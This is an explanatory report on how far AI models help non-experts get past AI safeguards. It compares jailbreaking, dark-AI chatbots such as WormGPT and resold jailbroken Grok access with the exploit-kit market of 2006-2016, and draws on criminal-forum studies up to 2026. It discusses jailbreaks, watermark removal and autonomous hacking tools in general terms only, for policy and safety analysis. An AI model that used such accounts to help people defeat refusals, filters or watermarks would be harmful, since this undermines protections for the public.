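# How far AI models help non-experts get past AI safeguards

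## What AI safeguards protect, and what it means for a non-expert to get past them

Companies that offer AI models to the public put protections, called safeguards, in and around them, because a model that can explain chemistry, write software or produce a convincing photograph can also do so for someone who intends harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, describes safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures developers use to try to "prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models".

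Skilled people do defeat safeguards, but much of the recent worry is about people without special skills, who might now ask an AI model to do the skilled part for them. Judging how far this happens requires clear definitions, because researchers, companies and journalists use "novice" and "uplift" in several senses and often call quite different events a "bypass".

### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers train a model before release to refuse certain requests, so that it does not give harmful help to anyone who asks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, describes the usual training. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, including refusals. They then have people or other AI models compare the model's answers, and adjust it towards the preferred ones. This training changes the model's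 surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, so a user may still be able to draw out a harmful answer. An input or conversation that does this is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak, as the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term, overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

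A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate program that checks what users send and what the model returns. The company running the service uses it to block harmful exchanges that the model's training didn't prevent. Many filters are themselves language models, and some can check an answer while the main model is still producing it. When a filter flags an exchange, the company can withhold the answer, end the session or pass the exchange to a human reviewer. The company also has to choose how strict to make the filter, because one that catches more harmful requests will usually block more harmless ones too, such as medical questions.

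Watermarks are meant to stop people from passing off AI-generated content as genuine. A watermark is a signal that the developer places in the content so that a detector can later recognise where it came from. In an image the signal is a faint pattern across the pixels, and in text it is a slight bias in the choice of words. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that watermarks cannot prevent misuse, though they make it harder to stay anonymous afterwards. A watermark would hardly count as a misuse safeguard under the AI Security Institute's definition, since the user already has the content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts contributed to, does list watermarks among technical safeguards, and this wider usage is more common. A well-known example is Google's SynthID. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, anyone can now submit an image,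 video or audio file to its detector, which covers content from Google and from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Watermarks can fail because people may strip them from AI-made content or forge them onto something real.

Access limits control who can use a model and which of its functions they can use. The company hosting the model enforces them to keep its riskier abilities away from people it has no reason to trust. It may verify users' identities, reserve some functions for approved customers, or release a model to a small group first. The argument for such limits is that refusals and filters mostly have only the words of a request to go on. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. For example, a virologist and a would-be poisoner may type the same sentence. A system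 that judges by content alone will therefore refuse some legitimate users and serve some dangerous ones, however well it judges content. Wybitul proposes matching sensitive categories of answer to verified credentials, such as an institutional affiliation.

Developers generally use several of these safeguards together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call this strategy defence-in-depth and sort the layers by stage: some are built into the model during training, some are part of the product built on it, and some, such as watermarks, apply after the content has left the product. A request might get past the model's refusal but be caught by an output filter. If it gets past the filter too, the company may still notice the pattern of use and close the account. A description of a safeguard failure is therefore seldom complete unless it specifies which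 layer failed and whether the others were switched on at the time.

Safeguards are considerably weaker when a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, for anyone to download. Such an open-weight model comes with whatever refusals its developer trained into it. But the person who downloads a copy decides whether to run any filter, doesn't risk having an account closed, and can alter the model itself, all without the developer's oversight.

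### Three ways to come by a bypass

Someone with no technical background could get a working bypass for one of these safeguards in three ways, only one of which involves AI assistance in the relevant sense.

A person who gets past an AI system's safeguards may have discovered the weakness themselves. Red teams, which developers and governments engage to attack systems, ordinarily find weaknesses this way, using their own skill and patience. An amateur can also find one through luck or persistence. In either case a human found the weakness, even though the target was an AI system.

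A non-expert who gets past a safeguard may have used a tool that somebody else packaged. A packaged tool is a method turned into a product or script that people can use without understanding it, so the skill involved is its maker's. The exploit kits of the 2000s and 2010s were packaged tools for attacking ordinary software. For AI safeguards, a simple example is a jailbreak text copied from a forum. A more elaborate one is an open-weight model that another person has already altered to switch off its refusals, and Bengio and colleagues note that many such models are in circulation.

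The non-expert may instead have asked an AI model to produce the bypass. The person states the goal, and the model does the work that would otherwise have required an expert. It proposes an approach, writes whatever the approach requires, and may try again after a failure. Testers already use the same idea legitimately. The AI Security Institute includes automatic robustness testing with AI techniques among the kinds of evidence it suggests developers gather about their safeguards.

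Only this last way is AI uplift. Public discussion often conflates the three because they all involve AI and can all end with an unskilled person getting a harmful answer from a chatbot. Official wording can also blur the distinction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" among the risks it covers, but a cheap rented tool also lowers those barriers, even if neither its maker nor its user ever consulted a model.

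If most unskilled people get their bypasses from packages, a developer gains most by finding the packages, fixing the weakness each one relies on and pursuing the sellers. If models produce the bypasses, those measures will matter less, because a user whose bypass has stopped working can ask a model for another. The developer would then have to examine what its own models will help people do to other systems.

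Real cases can mix the three. An expert might use AI to build a package that thousands of beginners then buy. The expert gets uplift, while the beginners get a product that would have served them equally well if it had been built by hand. A beginner might also ask a model to repair a broken package. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of help with plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. In "generative" uplift, the model helps to make a plan from nothing, and in "revisionist" uplift, it helps to improve an existing plan. The repaired package would count as revisionist uplift. The beginner has had some help from AI, but much less than the finished result might suggest.

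### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is a person without training in the skill that a particular bypass would otherwise need. Expertise is specific to a subject, so the term means little unless the skill is named. A fraudster who writes fluent, persuasive messages may be a novice programmer, and an engineering student who writes code every day may know almost no microbiology. Getting past a refusal mostly takes practice in how models respond to different wording. Removing a watermark unaided would take some knowledge of image processing, and altering an open-weight model would take some experience of training models. Getting around an identity check may need no technical skill, only a talent for deception.

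Companies' own definitions of a non-expert come largely from work on weapons, and they require more knowledge than the everyday meaning does. OpenAI's framework describes a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Gupta and colleagues are more specific, setting a minimum and a maximum level of training. For biology, a participant must have completed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science, and may be studying for a degree in the field but must not have finished it. They exclude people below the minimum on the grounds that someone with no technical grounding could not act on a model's instructions anyway. They exclude people above the maximum because those people could already do a good deal without the model, which would make its effect harder to measure. The nuclear field has no minimum because introductory physics courses teach little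 that bears on smuggling, the main danger there.

These rules are sensible for the question Gupta and colleagues ask. But they also mean that "non-experts" may be half-trained biology students in one study and members of the general public in another, and results for one group don't automatically apply to the other. Non-experts also differ in their familiarity with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers screen participants for it, because someone who uses chatbots all day may get much more out of one than an equally untrained person who does not.

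### Uplift and marginal uplift

Uplift is the gain in what a person achieves with AI assistance over what the same person achieves without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses the word in much this way, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an uplift study as a measurement of human performance on a task with and without AI. Where the task has a clear outcome, such as getting past a given filter or not, the calculation is a subtraction:

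uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually compare two similar groups, one with the model and one without. The model's effect can be zero, or negative if it leads people to try approaches that don't work.

The trouble lies in the words "without AI". A person who has no model is rarely a person with no help, as there are search engines, forums, knowledgeable friends and packaged tools. Marginal uplift takes these into account by comparing AI with the best help already available:

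marginal uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with the best other help

The two figures differ by the amount that existing help adds over no help. When a good packaged tool is cheap and easy to find, that amount is large, and a model could show impressive uplift over no help while adding almost nothing to what people can already do.

Authors do not distinguish between uplift and marginal uplift. The British government's description of the approach of its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) defined uplift evaluations as comparisons with existing tools such as internet search. Gupta and colleagues measure uplift against publicly available research and tools. Both are closer to marginal uplift, although a search engine is not necessarily the best help available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that OpenAI has also used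 "uplift" to mean the improvement of one model version over another. It recommends that any claim state the population, the outcome and the alternative against which the researchers measured the change.

How much a model appears to help also depends on the date of the tools it is compared with. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices create biological and chemical threats. A fixed baseline can reveal a large change that builds up in small steps, which could be missed if each new model were compared only with the one before. But it cannot show whether withholding a particular model would make any difference now, when people have many others to choose from. That requires a comparison with current tools and rival models, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks of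 open-weight releases. It adds that most current evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

### Four questions for any reported bypass

A report of a bypass should say who made the attempt, since "a user" could be a professional tester with several weeks or a teenager with one evening. The AI Security Institute gives developers similar advice, to state which threat actors they have in mind when they say what a safeguard must prevent. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on whether they have the skill the bypass requires, whatever their other qualifications.

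Marginal uplift is the difference between what a person did with AI and what they could have done without it. It is often the hardest thing to determine from a real incident, because there is no comparison group. Sometimes there are hints, such as a record of what the person had managed before, or a packaged tool on sale at the time that did the same job.

Getting a model to comply is only part of getting past its safeguards, because the result must also be useful to the non-expert. The AI Security Institute cautions that compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. A novice may not notice when a jailbroken model gives a wrong answer. Success is simpler to judge for an image watermark, where the detector must miss the signal and the image must remain good enough for its owner's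 intended use.

How long a bypass lasts matters, particularly to a non-expert, who may be unable to repair it when it stops working. Developers watch for new jailbreaks, retrain their models and adjust their filters. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the AI Security Institute recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly. Developers can't fix an altered copy of an open-weight model in this way, and the copy will keep working for as long as somebody has the file.

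## Exploit kits and rented attacks, 2006 to 2016

Between about 2006 and 2016, criminals bought and rented exploit kits, which attacked known software flaws automatically. A typical kit ran on a web server and tried to infect visitors' computers through flaws in their browsers or in browser plug-ins such as Java and Flash. Writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of such a flaw, takes considerable skill. People who used a kit did not need that skill, which makes kits a natural comparison for AI assistance.

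The trade also left much evidence. Security companies recorded attacks on millions of computers, and one researcher gained access to an exploit market and read seven years of its records.

### From kits for sale to kits for rent

Simple attack toolkits existed in the 1990s, but kits that attacked web browsers date from about 2006. *How Attack Toolkits Impact the Cyber-Underground* (Prince, 2011) gives the history according to the security company Symantec. WebAttacker appeared in 2006 with exploits for seven known flaws and sold for $15. MPack came out the same year and first sold for $1,000. By the start of 2011, kits cost between a few hundred and several thousand dollars.

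Buyers of these early kits usually paid once and ran the software on a server they had to find themselves. The exploits lost value as victims updated their computers. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, removed much of this work. Its author rented out servers with the kit already installed and handled hosting and updates (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012, *Manufacturing Compromise*). Rents ran from $50 for the shortest term to $500 for a month, including customer support. Phoenix, a kit sold outright, cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 a few years later.

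Blackhole's author was a Russian in his twenties known as "Paunch". Krebs on Security (2013), a cybercrime news site, reported that he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month, according to Group-IB, a Russian security company that helped with the police investigation. If all that income came from rentals, it would amount to a hundred month-long rentals or a thousand of the shortest ones each month. The thousand customers may therefore be everyone who ever rented the kit, with far fewer active at any one time.

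Russian police arrested Paunch and about a dozen others in October 2013. In April 2016 a court sentenced Paunch to seven years in a penal colony, according to Krebs on Security (2016), which gave his name as Dmitry Fedotov. Other kits soon took Blackhole's place. Threatpost's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Author Arrested in Russia* noted that the distributors of Reveton, a ransomware program, had moved to a rival kit called WhiteHole. By 2015 the leading kit was Angler, which Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) links to attacks on Flash and Microsoft's Silverlight. Angler disappeared in mid-2016, after more arrests in Russia.

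Kits also lost many of the flaws they depended on. In 2013 browser makers began to block the Java plug-in, and a Java update tightened its default security settings. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, found that new Java exploits, once the most common kind in a large Russian market, became scarce there after 2013. In 2016 Trend Micro still described Flash as the software that kits most often targeted, but browsers later blocked it too.

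### The division of labour

A profitable attack required more skills than writing exploits, and Grier and colleagues describe a market in which different people supplied each part. The kit's author provided working exploits. The renter brought a malicious program to install on victims' computers and decided how to make money from it. Traffic suppliers provided the visitors, many of them from hacked legitimate websites. One supplier paid its affiliates between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits. Some services combined the kit and the traffic, so customers paid for a number of infected computers.

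Kit authors could also pay for other people's skills. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author was buying custom exploits for a second kit, which he offered to far fewer customers. Threatpost reported that Cool, the expensive kit attributed to him, rented for close to $10,000 a month, about twenty times as much as Blackhole. The customers for these custom exploits had money to spend and were probably not beginners.

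A beginner with a few hundred dollars could still buy most of what an attack required, but finding a trustworthy seller was harder. Allodi needed about six months and some Russian to get into the Russian market, which the study calls RuMarket to hide its real name. Its administrators checked applicants' backgrounds and expected them to have been active on related hacking forums. They introduced these checks after a prominent member was arrested in 2013 and later relaxed them. For part of the period, a complete outsider would have had trouble getting in, even though using the tools sold there took little technical knowledge.

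### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops responding, also became available to rent in these years. Services known as booters carried out the attacks from machines the operator controlled, so the customer only had to choose a target and pay. Allodi mentions booters and exploit kits as tools that security researchers suspect Russian attackers built.

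Unlike exploit kit customers, booter customers needed no malicious program and no plan for selling stolen data, and some wanted only to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters therefore probably reached people who would never have rented a kit. But they could do much less, since the outage usually ended when the attack did and the customer gained no access to the target's computer.

### How much of the attack volume involved kits

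Symantec reported in January 2011 that toolkits were behind most web attacks, though Prince's account gives no exact share. Prince does report that, among the toolkits Symantec detected on malicious websites between July 2009 and June 2010, MPack accounted for 48%, NeoSploit for 31% and Zeus for 19%. Symantec sold protection against such attacks, and it could count only the ones its own systems recognised.

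Grier and colleagues tried to measure the share directly by tracing about 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had identified in the spring of 2012. Just over 47% of the starting websites sent visitors to a recognisable exploit kit, including 28% that sent them to Blackhole. Another 49% led straight to a malicious program, with no sign of what had delivered it, so the true share for kits could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The paper's summary gives 92% for nine kits, but this seems to include the direct links, so 47% is the safer figure.

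In *Quantitative assessment of risk reduction with cybercrime black market monitoring*, Allodi, Shim and Massacci listed 126 flaws that more than 90 kits could exploit and compared the list with some 90 million attacks that Symantec recorded between 2009 and 2012. The listed flaws made up about a fifth of all the flaws under attack. At the peak, in September 2011, they accounted for about 40% of the attacks. For browsers and plug-ins alone, the share came close to 100%.

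Allodi and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that these attacks came through kits. Someone who had never used a kit could have attacked the same flaws. Kit authors also had good reason to choose flaws that other attackers had already found useful, so a flaw may have been included in a kit because it was popular, rather than becoming popular because of the kit.

Attacks on a secret software flaw can increase sharply once the flaw becomes public. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras describe a study they had published the year before. They searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, and found 18. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 had each affected fewer than 1,000 of these computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000. Part of the increase could have come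 from attackers disguising the same malicious file in many versions. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it, and think it more likely that the makers of other malware reused exploits already known to work.

This is good evidence that attacks can multiply once more than a few people know a technique. It is weaker evidence about the effect of packaging attacks into kits, because disclosure informs skilled attackers as well as unskilled ones, and the study did not separate exploits that spread through kits from those that spread in other ways. Somebody had also thought each of the 18 flaws worth exploiting in secret, so an ordinary flaw might attract much less interest when disclosed.

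Allodi's later study comes closest to linking the market to the attacks. Between 2010 and 2017, vendors in RuMarket offered 38 packages, containing 89 exploits for 57 flaws. Six of the packages were exploit kits for rent, at a median price of $400 for about three weeks. Exploits sold on their own cost much more, with packages averaging about $3,000. Kit rents fell over the period, although this trend is based on only a few kits.

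Allodi then checked which exploits matched flaws that Symantec had seen attackers use on a large scale. The fullest version of the statistical model, leaving out a term for differences between vendors, was:

log-odds of large-scale use = 6.75 + 1.10 × log(replies) − 1.01 × log(price) − 2.41 × (1 if the flaw is less severe, otherwise 0)

"Replies" is the number of responses to the advertisement, and "price" is for the whole package. With natural logarithms, an advertisement with 2.7 times as many replies had about three times the odds of large-scale use, while a package that cost 2.7 times as much had a little over a third of the odds. Cheap exploits whose advertisements drew many replies were therefore the most likely to be used in mass attacks.

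The result fits the idea that easy access leads to more attacks, but Allodi says it cannot establish a cause. An exploit that works well will attract both discussion and use. The sample is also lopsided, because only 12 of the 78 exploits in this part of the study lacked matching large-scale attacks.

### More attackers, or more attacks from each

The total number of attacks is a product of two quantities:

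attacks = number of attackers × average attacks per attacker

Exploit kits could have raised either the number of attackers or the average number of computers each one infected. A newcomer who rents a kit adds to the number of attackers, while an experienced gang that rents the same kit saves time and can infect more computers. Both would look the same in Symantec's records, which count attacks and files but not the people responsible. None of the studies above can separate the two effects by attack volume alone.

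Some evidence does point to more attackers. Group-IB's figure of more than 1,000 Blackhole customers is the most direct. Allodi found only 22 vendors of identifiable exploits in RuMarket over seven years, so it seems that few people wrote exploits and far more used them. Grier and colleagues found that 77% of the final web domains running kits installed only one family of malicious program each, while Blackhole as a whole installed more families than any other kit. We would expect this if many separate groups were renting Blackhole. But the number of families doesn't establish the number of groups, because one group can run several programs and many people can buy the same one.

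Other findings suggest that established criminals were getting more done. Grier and colleagues estimated that 35% of the traffic to exploit sites went to sites installing a program called ZeroAccess. Its distributors used kits as one of several channels, along with pirated software and services that sold access to infected computers. Reveton's distributors changed kits when it suited them. Neither group looks like beginners who depended on a single product.

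It is also unclear how many of Blackhole's customers were non-experts. Marc Fossi, who edited Symantec's 2011 report, told Prince that "a novice attacker can mount a sophisticated attack campaign" with a kit. That reasonably describes what kits made possible, but it does not show who rented them. A customer might have been a capable programmer who found $500 a month cheaper than doing the work, or someone who knew a great deal about bank fraud but nothing about exploits. Only the second would count as a non-expert in the skill that the kit replaced, and even that person would not have been new to crime. Allodi writes only that lower prices "may" bring in "wannabe-criminals" and calls for more research.

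Records of what customers did before they first rented a kit would help to settle the question. So would tracking a kit's customers after it shut down, since those who depended on it would tend to give up, while skilled ones would carry on by other means. The arrest of Blackhole's author was an opportunity to do this, but press reports from the time cover established operations such as Reveton rather than smaller customers.

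Kits probably increased the number of attackers. More than a thousand people probably could not all have written reliable browser exploits themselves, given how few were selling them. But nobody measured the increase, and rising attack totals are a poor guide to it. More computers were coming online in these years, and attackers could reach more money through them, which would have encouraged attacks even without kits.

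### What made the kits useful to unskilled people

Kits worked for people who did not understand them because an exploit behaves in much the same way on every computer with the same flaw, whoever launches it. It also does not have to work often. Grier and colleagues cite success rates of 9% to 14% for Blackhole, based on screenshots of the kit's own control panel. That was enough when visitors cost a fraction of a cent each and a failed attempt lost the attacker almost nothing.

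Support from the kit's author mattered at least as much, because a kit would soon have stopped working without maintenance. The web domains that hosted exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours, as security companies and hosting providers worked to block them. Blackhole's author replaced the domains for customers who rented a server, so renters could keep operating without knowing how to respond to a block.

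Buyers seem to have valued this kind of service. Half of the kits in RuMarket were still being discussed more than 500 days after release, compared with about 220 days for the other kinds of package. Allodi suggests that the others attracted less interest partly because they were harder to use. Forum users today similarly prefer ready-made scripts.

Old exploits stayed useful because victims were slow to update their software. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, studied how 8.4 million computers received the updates, or patches, for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs. When an exploit appeared, typically at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. A patch took a median of 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. For Flash the median was 247 days, and many Flash patches never reached half within the study. Security analysts, the quickest group,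 took 18 days.

These delays helped kit authors, who seldom relied on secret flaws. When an exploit first appeared in RuMarket as part of a kit, the flaw it used had typically been public for 294 days. Kit authors could use flaws that other people had found and still have many unpatched computers to attack months later.

People who rented exploit kits also needed a way to make money, since few would have paid $500 a month without expecting to get it back. They used infected computers to steal passwords and banking details or to sell worthless antivirus software to frightened owners. They could also sell access to the computers to other criminals, which especially helped beginners because they could earn something without learning how to commit fraud. People who used booters did not always need a profit, as a grudge may be motive enough when an attack is cheap.

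### Repairing one service or millions of computers

The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to repairing flaws. When a software company fixed a flaw in Flash, each computer stayed vulnerable until it received the update. Nappa and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical Windows user had to deal with 14 update mechanisms. Half of the computers in their own study had two copies of Flash, so an owner could update one and remain exposed through the other. Automatic updates helped less than one might expect. The median time to reach half of the vulnerable computers was 27 days with them and 41 days without.

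Exploit kits could earn money from flaws that had been public for most of a year, because some users were slow to update their software. A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can change the model's safeguards for all users at once, so a packaged jailbreak may stop working for every buyer on the same day. The seller must then find a new method, so buyers would depend even more on the seller's continuing support.

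A company can fix a jailbreak centrally only if it notices it, which is difficult when buyers use it quietly. The fix may also be incomplete. A software patch can remove a particular programming error, but training a model to refuse one form of a request may leave other forms working. The company also cannot fix downloaded copies of open-weight models.

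## Criminal forums since ChatGPT

Members of criminal forums, where sellers of exploit kits found many of their customers, have been discussing AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their posts are among the few records of what people with little technical skill try to do with AI models outside experiments.

The broadest study of these posts is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). Its title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person could run an entire criminal business with AI agents. In "vibercrime", people get chatbots to write code they may not fully understand (known as vibe coding), while the criminal economy stays much as it was. Hughes and colleagues found traces of both up to mid-2026, but no major disruption and little sign that AI had made up for the skills newcomers lacked.

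### How the researchers chose what to read

The posts come from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts from online forums. It holds more than 100 million posts, on subjects from hacking and account theft to romance scams and cheating in video games. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept 97,895 threads (opening posts with their replies) started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

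Many of these threads have little to do with AI, because a whole thread was included if one post contained a word as common as "model". When software grouped the threads by subject, only 11 of the 122 subjects concerned AI, and those never had more than 100 threads a month. The true number is probably higher, because the software could not assign a subject to 43.7% of the threads on one site's AI boards.

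Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of subjects. They used an AI model to pick the remaining 2,603 by searching for discussions of vibe coding and its criminal counterpart, "vibe hacking". One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About a fifth of the threads the AI model selected were irrelevant, and it almost always put threads in the wrong category. It put 106 threads in the category for people who said AI had personally helped them overcome a barrier. An accurate count of such people would have been valuable, but the researchers could not use this one. They also found that the model's selection would have been misleading by itself, because long discussions of coding took the place of more common uses of AI. Their conclusions therefore depend mainly on their own reading of the threads.

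The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and analysed 575 of them closely. The AI model selected 548 of the 575, so at most 27 were chosen only by other sampling methods. This makes the findings for 2026 weaker than those for earlier years.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

"Dark AI" products are chatbots sold for use in crime, usually with a promise that they refuse nothing. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, is the best known. Sellers often said they had also trained their models on hacking material. New products kept appearing on most of the major forums until late 2024, and journalists and security companies publicized them widely.

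Forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who tried the products were pleased with a chatbot that would discuss crime, usually in very general terms, but complained that its code didn't work without an expert's help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in using these products to learn or to build working tools. The apparent developers of one widely reported product eventually wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". It ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, and they pointed out that anyone could use the same model directly.

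An earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which Hughes and colleagues cite, looked at 212 such services in 2023 and found that they relied on eight underlying AI services. Lin and colleagues got basic attack code and phishing emails from them, so at least some of the products worked. But the sellers had mostly packaged other people's work, and their customers were buying a ready-made bypass, as exploit kit customers had bought ready-made exploits.

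Forum members talked less about Dark AI from early 2024 as they turned to jailbreaking mainstream models, but the products are still sold. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported that the security company Halcyon had seen a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. Three months later, Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, described a new subscription service found by another security company, Sophos. Both companies sell protection against cybercrime, so they have a commercial interest in reporting such threats. A rise in advertising also doesn't show that the products work, just as WormGPT's fame didn't show that it worked.

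The newer products may still be more useful than WormGPT if they give access to stronger models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) covered research into a subscription chatbot that promised criminals "no filters, no guardrails". The researchers found that its operators were reselling jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's mainstream model. The service had a public price list and appeared in Google's search results, so a beginner could have found it with much less effort than getting into a Russian exploit market.

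### Why beginners preferred ready-made scripts

Forum members sell scripts for many kinds of attack and often give them away once the scripts become less effective. Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools helped people with little skill less than these scripts did. They did not measure success rates, but their finding suggests that AI added little to what beginners could already do.

The difference seems to come from what happens when the code fails. Somebody has usually tested a script that is already circulating, and other members may know how to fix it. A beginner with faulty code from a chatbot has to work out what went wrong. Several members said that without some programming knowledge, a person could not tell which part had broken or even explain the problem to the model. When one member posted instructions for using a model to hide malware from antivirus software, a more experienced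 member replied that malware made this way would make security analysts' jobs easy.

Members who could already program were more positive. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for a routine email task before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. But most success stories were about members' day jobs or hobbies, and Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw.

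Criminals got more use from AI in schemes that needed little programming. They used chatbots to fill spam websites, write e-books and produce messages for romance scams. This often earned them a few hundred dollars a week and took a lot of manual editing. Much of it did not require a jailbreak, because a request for a blog post or a friendly message looks harmless and a model is unlikely to refuse it.

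Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers also come to the forums for friendship and a sense of belonging, which they value as much as the technical knowledge, so a chatbot that taught hacking well would replace only part of what they came for. Long threads about Dark AI were partly shared entertainment. Some members complained about AI-written replies because they wanted to talk to people.

This may be true of forum members but not of everyone who wants to learn. People who are content to learn from a chatbot have less reason to join a forum, and would not appear in the data. Forum data may therefore make company seem more important for learning, and AI less useful, than they really are.

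### The short life of shared jailbreaks

In the first two years after ChatGPT's release, forum members had some success with jailbreaks for mainstream models. From late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many thought DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had weaker safeguards than its American rivals.

Jailbreaking was still a major subject in 2026, but Hughes and colleagues describe the methods as increasingly elaborate. This matters particularly to non-experts because anyone can copy a block of text into a chatbot, but some of the newer methods require users to set up specialist software.

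Some members switched to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working. They found these models slower and generally much less capable than the mainstream ones. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because running an open-source model took considerable expertise and computing power.

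Forum members had some experience relevant to jailbreaking. One described jailbreaking as a kind of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access, and many fraudsters do that for a living. Someone who cannot program may still be good at writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If people with this experience struggled to find working jailbreaks, the general public would probably have struggled more.

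However, these complaints are about jailbreaks that people shared openly. AI companies can read open forums, so a published method is likely to stop working sooner than a secret one. Anyone who finds a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret or sell it privately. Working jailbreaks may therefore have been more common, and lasted longer, than the public discussions suggest.

### AI coding becomes ordinary in 2026

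From January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They used it mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it, and many people announced a finished project but then could not make money from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that skilled members were still the only ones using AI coding effectively.

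Coders on the forums reported falling prices and less freelance work. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reported that Sophos found similar fears in its own analysis of underground forums. If customers stopped hiring coders because they could use AI instead, some people without coding skills must have been getting usable results. But prices would also fall if skilled coders were using AI to take on more work. The available evidence does not show which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that non-experts had gained much.

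Requests and offers for AI-related services also increased, including for removing the watermarks that mainstream AI models add to images. Hughes and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no prices or customer numbers. They also don't specify whether the watermarks were visible logos or hidden signals, which take far more skill to remove. People who buy such services want someone else to do the work, but this is weak evidence about how many people can remove a hidden watermark.

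Beginners who pay for help may also lose their money. Forum members complained of more scams in 2026, many of them fake offers of access to Claude. Someone who lacks the skill to make a bypass would also find it hard to judge whether a seller has one.

Up to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI agents that automated the running of criminal services. That may have begun to change. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Bitsight about an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. The tool ran on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI model. Bitsight also reported a 67% rise in talk about AI agents, though this proves little. The sale of the tool is a sign of change because Hughes and colleagues had argued that a market would appear once AI tools became truly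 useful to criminals.

### Six stages in the growth of a criminal technology

Hughes and colleagues explain the slow adoption of AI with a framework that Anderson, Clayton and colleagues set out in *Silicon den* in 2021. It treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs with many of the same problems as a technology start-up. One important difference, the team explained on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, is that criminals cannot raise money from investors, so they have to pay for new products out of their profits.

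The framework has six stages, and a technology may stall at any of them. Hughes and colleagues do not apply it specifically to bypassing AI safeguards, but their findings suggest roughly which stage that has reached.

| Stage | What it covers | Bypassing AI safeguards up to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What makes the activity possible | Capable models are easy to reach, and some people want what the models refuse |
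| Barriers to entry | Skills and resources a newcomer needs | Fairly low in 2023, higher from late 2024 as working jailbreaks became scarce |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond early experiments | Sellers offer criminal chatbots, jailbroken access and image services |
| Bottlenecks | What slows growth | Shared jailbreaks soon stop working, so sellers must keep finding new ones |
| Weak defenders | Whether defenders are absent or ineffective | AI companies are active and can change a hosted model for every user at once |
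| Saturation | Competition and other limits to growth | No clear sign of this for bypasses |

The trade in packaged bypasses was therefore starting to scale up, but short-lived jailbreaks and active defenders were holding it back. A seller with little money would struggle to keep paying for replacement jailbreaks.

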